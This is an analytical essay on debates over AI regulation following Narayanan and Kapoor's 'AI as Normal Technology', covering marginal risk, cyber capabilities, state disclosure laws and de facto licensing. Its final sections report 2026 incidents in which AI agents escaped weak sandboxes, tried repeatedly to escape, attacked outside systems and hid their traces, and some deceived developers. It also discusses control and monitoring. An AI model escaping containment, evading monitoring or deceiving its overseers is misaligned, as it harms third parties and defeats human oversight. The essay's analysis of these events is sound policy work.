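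In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) fear that the AI industry will ask for more research before it is regulated, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for decades. They criticise *AI Snake Oil* for arguing against acting on speculative estimates of risk. They also criticise a 2024 article by Narayanan and 16 other researchers, which asked for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong policies. The article did not disclose that five of his co-authors had ties to companies.

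Casper and colleagues mainly argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past experience can also be reassuring until the first disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

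Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, as an ingredient ban does for a food company. A process rule governs how the developer does it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such policies, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

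Narayanan and Kapoor support much of that list, so the dispute is narrower than the comparison with tobacco suggests. They have asked for mandatory disclosure since 2023, and Narayanan and his co-authors acknowledged in their 2025 proposals that industries had used calls for evidence to delay action. The remaining question is when to stop waiting. The 2025 proposals included "if-then" rules, under which a government decides in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could still agree on the response. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course on open models would be more useful with a trigger of this kind, although a trigger would not protect against a harm that comes without warning.

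### Judging a model by what it adds

Evidence that criminals use a model does not show that the model has made anyone less safe, since they might have done as well without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. They applied them to automated searches for software flaws as follows:

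1. **Identify the threat.** Hackers, from individuals to states, use an open model to find flaws they can attack.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already have automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. They need to find only one useful flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools, add layers of protection, and pay rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report flaws.
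4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, the team knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model in this way. Closed models might not be much safer, since a developer cannot easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Language models also improve the defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
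6. **State the assumptions.** The team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. It also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Those answers produced the low rating for software flaws. The team also examined seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. The framework is a clear improvement on only showing that a model can produce something dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of or weigh a model's risks against its benefits. The baseline is also a problem, because if each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a regulator who always compares it with its predecessor may approve them all while the total risk keeps growing.

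### Did defenders keep up in 2026?

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor based their optimism about cyberattacks on the history of the internet. When worms first spread, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society responded with bug bounties, safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching, rather than restricting access to computers. For years, anyone could download automated tools that were far better than humans at some kinds of bug-finding, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they knew their own systems better. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the early period was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

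By then, there was a much stronger tool, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but held back from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software first. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

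Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. On about fifteen tests combined, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausibly three to thirteen). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free access to Anthropic's models, so the rise may reflect more searching.

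The AI tool Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Developers had audited curl heavily for years and had already scanned it with other AI tools. Resilience should look roughly like this when it works, with a very strong tool finding almost nothing to attack. Most software gets far less care than curl.

Finding flaws helps only if somebody repairs them and users install the repair. Epoch AI concluded in June that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. The October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks also suggests a need for faster patching, because the fixes showed the attacker where to look. The defenders with the most resources kept up with the search for flaws in the spring of 2026, but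 these figures do not show how quickly hospitals and schools installed the fixes.

Glasswing doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* classes it as differential access, giving defenders a capability while keeping it from others. The 2024 assumption that defenders would have the better tools held here because a company restricted its model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such restrictions may help briefly, but they think Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants are not enough.

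Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to extend AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, beyond technology companies to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want bug bounties to cover more than technology firms' products. These measures would help the right places, but a hospital that already has too few technicians to install patches would also need more people to fix the additional problems found.

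### Stopping a biological attack downstream

For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the steps after an attacker has the information, which take materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence matches a known pathogen before they ship it. Governments can track access to dangerous materials, and AI can help assess the risk of new compounds. Trusted experts can look for gaps in these checks by trying to make something dangerous with AI's help. The same measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

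Several of these measures closely resemble nonproliferation, because they keep dangerous things away from most people and compulsory screening would inconvenience honest laboratories too. But they control physical goods, as nuclear controls do, so Narayanan and Kapoor's position is consistent, provided that attackers cannot order from a supplier who does not screen.

Biology is also where Narayanan and Kapoor get the least support from Marchant and Stevens, their source for resilience. Marchant and Stevens favor precaution for modifying flu viruses because an escaped virus could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Deaths from a pandemic cannot be undone the way a hacked power grid can be restored. If AI began to replace practical laboratory skill, it would weaken one of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on and strengthen the case for restricting the models themselves.

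### Why governments neglect resilience

Advocates on both sides support transparency, audits and safe harbours, yet in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had still seen no concrete federal action on them. They blame the American system of government, arguing that decades of extra procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made the federal government bad at the work resilience requires. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and officials have to build early-warning systems and get information quickly to everyone who might be attacked.

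Restricting AI companies is easier than building resilience. A president can attempt it alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Restriction is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

This explanation is convincing, and it weakens their programme. Narayanan and Kapoor judge licensing by how it would work in practice, with evasion and industry influence. Resilience should be judged the same way, by what an underfunded and slow government would deliver to a rural hospital. Some of the work can go ahead without the federal government, as Glasswing did, but private companies have less reason to protect organisations that are not their customers. Restriction also needs a capable government, at least if it is to last.

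Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments repair normal policymaking, since later technologies will require it too. They expect that governments that fail to invest in resilience will eventually have to impose more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

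## How have policymakers and safety advocates responded?

American states have mostly passed the kind of AI law that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which requires companies to disclose and report but not to apply for a licence. In June 2026, a month after the two warned about burdensome restrictions, the federal government instead forced one company to withdraw two models. Safety advocates have accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice but rejected the view of AI behind it. The pair's work has met with a lot of agreement but has clearly changed few decisions.

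### Open models and California's first bill

In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on powerful models with published weights. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not mandate restrictions on such models but keep collecting evidence about them, so that it could act later if the risks grew.

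NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risks and benefits, much as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had proposed five months earlier. Their paper is a likely source of the approach, but the agency also drew on public comments and a list of factors in Biden's executive order, so it is unclear how much the paper mattered.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated developers directly. It covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risks and be able to shut down any such model they controlled. This was not licensing, because the bill neither required the state's permission nor banned models above a compute threshold, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

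Critics still objected that the bill regulated development instead of the harms that come from use, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Many thought it would damage open models. Wiener replied that he had listened to open-source developers, for example by setting a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle legislation about national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. His objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm depends on context.

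Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the opposition to many scholars' rejection of the premises behind the bill. They base this on personal experience, and it may describe their academic colleagues better than the opposition as a whole. The objections about innovation, competitiveness and federal authority are practical, and someone could raise all of them and still agree with Wiener about the danger.

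### What the states enacted

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani, who had worked with Narayanan and Kapoor on open models, was a lead writer of the group's 2025 report, which favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener then revised his next bill, SB 53, to follow it. This is probably the clearest link between Narayanan and Kapoor's circle and a statute, though it depends on a co-author, and many other people contributed to the report.

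SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report serious risks. It also sets up a consortium to create a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, which could ease Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that only a few companies can do such research. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a later analysis for the same committee of the California Assembly, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

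New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

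None of these laws requires a licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor support disclosure, incident reporting and audits. The laws still match their position less closely than this suggests. California's law applies only above a compute threshold, and they consider such thresholds arbitrary. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, whereas the reports they proposed in 2023 would also have counted everyday failures such as wrong medical advice. A developer's safety framework also does nothing for a hospital that cannot patch its software. When the two wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, one of the few federal efforts they could mention was a letter from some members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks.

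### Licensing without a licensing law

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing, which they considered fairly mild. They were more worried by rumours of licensing requirements and by the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The order, issued in June, called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result licensing in practice.

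This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions escalate. Within a month, a government that had promised a voluntary scheme was deciding whether a company could offer its best models. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected the spread of open-weight models to drive the escalation, whereas the Commerce Department acted against closed models, which were available again after 19 days. One reversed decision shows that officials have a great deal of discretion, but it is weak evidence that control only ever grows.

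The episode also makes export controls look less harmless, because how modest a control is depends partly on how easily officials can extend it. Narayanan and Kapoor had called the controls on chips modest, yet the government applied the same kind of power to finished models without waiting for Congress to pass a licensing law.

A supporter of licensing could draw the opposite lesson, since a proper statute could set out the tests, the deadlines and a right of appeal. In November 2026, by contrast, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to bypassing normal lawmaking applies to this arrangement at least as strongly as to a licensing act. They have not settled what a government should do when it believes a new model is dangerous and the defences are not ready.

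### Can one take the advice without the premise?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes today's AI as a normal technology, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argues that we should treat it as one. Many readers have accepted one of these claims without the others.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI. He accepts its description of AI but is less sure of its prediction. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, he noted, economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. But cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets, he wrote, whereas an AI that writes its own code might build a better model, which then builds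 a better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives this kind of self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

Thompson argues for extraordinary regulation on the grounds that some dangers surprise even the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest on hacking and biological weapons, where they can list the defences in advance, and weaker on dangers nobody has foreseen. A licensing agency would also struggle with unforeseen dangers, since it can test only for harms that somebody has thought of, but it could at least delay a release while people looked for others.

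Thompson also wrote that someone who thinks AI is normal can let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, while someone who thinks it is abnormal can keep dangerous products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor fit neither description, because they tolerate chip controls and oppose product bans.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rejected the prediction in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written with the AI Futures Project. That group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses humans within a few years. The policy dispute follows from this disagreement about timing. If Alexander is right, defences built over a decade would come too late, and a government that waited for firm evidence might not get it in time to do much. He and the AI Futures Project therefore want governments to prepare for such dangers while they are still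 speculative.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave part of a post to explaining why a middle ground with *AI 2027* was hard to find. Later that year they published a joint essay with members of the AI 2027 team anyway, called *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides agreed on several points that matter for policy:

- Alignment is an unsolved problem, and AI systems should not control critical systems.
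- Transparency, auditing and incident reporting are useful.
- Governments need the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing.
- A secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be bad, and governments should watch for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. The other side agreed that AI is a normal technology until that point. Most of the measures they both support produce information, which each side expects to confirm its own view. Their agreement therefore leaves open what a government should do if the findings are bad.

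Some safety advocates also favour resilience and decentralised control, but for nearly the opposite reason to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They argue that slowing down is most dangerous for defenders if AI is abnormal and attackers are gaining abilities at an unprecedented rate. They reject the comparison between catastrophic AI risk and the asteroid YR4 because, in their view, the danger from AI depends on billions of choices people have yet to make about how to build and use it, which makes it more like the risk of nuclear war.

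This is a good objection. If the uncertainty is partly of that kind, research cannot show beforehand that the risk is zero, and a government that waits for an answer may wait indefinitely. The objection does not justify the numerical estimates, though, because nobody has a reliable model of those choices either.

People who see AI as a normal technology can also support more regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali (2025) agrees with them and looks for problems in four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He thinks policymakers neglect the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the market. These companies also design chips, build models and invest in AI firms, and he says cloud companies have favored firms they invested in over startups when allocating resources.

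Ramzanali cites the railroads as a precedent. By his account, they once had 90% of the market in coal, until the states and then the federal government passed laws against discriminatory pricing. He suggests similar equal-treatment rules for cloud companies, requirements that their services work together and, if necessary, splitting the companies up. These measures would restrict companies far more than disclosure does. They would also pass most of Narayanan and Kapoor's tests, since they respond to harm that has already occurred and apply to the companies causing it. They also address the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor feared licensing would cause.

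### Harm before release

A favourable review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, explains the three stages by which Narayanan and Kapoor think a technology spreads. Building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Most of their programme deals with the last two stages, when a product has users, customers and regulators, but the harm in the summer of 2026 came during invention.

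By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face in July was the best known. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) also cites attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

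MacCarthy and Beier argue that these cases need a new kind of rule because nobody had released the models, so rules about release or use would not have helped. OpenAI's testers put their agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, that was too weak to hold them, and did not monitor the agents as they repeatedly tried to escape. Better precautions might have worked, but MacCarthy and Beier see no guarantee for the future, since alignment is unsolved and every sandbox has flaws. A company that slows down alone may also lose to its rivals. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. They do not argue from the risk of extinction, and call the summer's debate about it a distraction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about speculative risk do not apply to their case.

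LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the new state disclosure laws may be ill-equipped for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. California, for example, counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. The European Union's AI Act covers such incidents better, and European regulators may share what they learn with American ones. But LawAI thinks similar incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

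In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that their 2025 essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in control, which means limiting and monitoring what an agent can do whether or not its goals are sound. Companies need better methods, usable tools based on existing research, and organisational changes that get people to use them. They expect extra money to achieve more when spent on control than on alignment. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging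 Face attack, but that more capable agents will require better ones.

Liability suits these incidents better than it suits misuse. When a company's own agents break into another firm, the company has the records and the victim knows whom to sue, whereas it is often hard to say how much a model contributed to a criminal's misuse of it. Standards for how a company runs its tests are harder to enforce, because someone has to inspect work that the company keeps private. Kapoor and Narayanan are now close to MacCarthy and Beier on this point, since both pairs would set rules for what happens inside the laboratory. They differ mainly in how much they trust control to keep up.

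Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers emerge gradually, because companies and the public learned of the rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that she was not sure another warning this clear would come in time.

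The agents' clumsiness is weak evidence for either side, because an agent that hid its traces well would not be on the list of known incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan have a stronger argument in the reaction to these incidents. Fairly small harms drew fierce criticism, which gave companies a reason to change before anything worse happened.

In October, Narayanan discussed the framework in The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Its title echoes the 2025 essay's argument that intelligence alone gives a system little power over its surroundings because people decide what it may control. But nobody had decided to give OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face. The argument therefore depends on precautions that Kapoor and Narayanan had wrongly expected companies to take.
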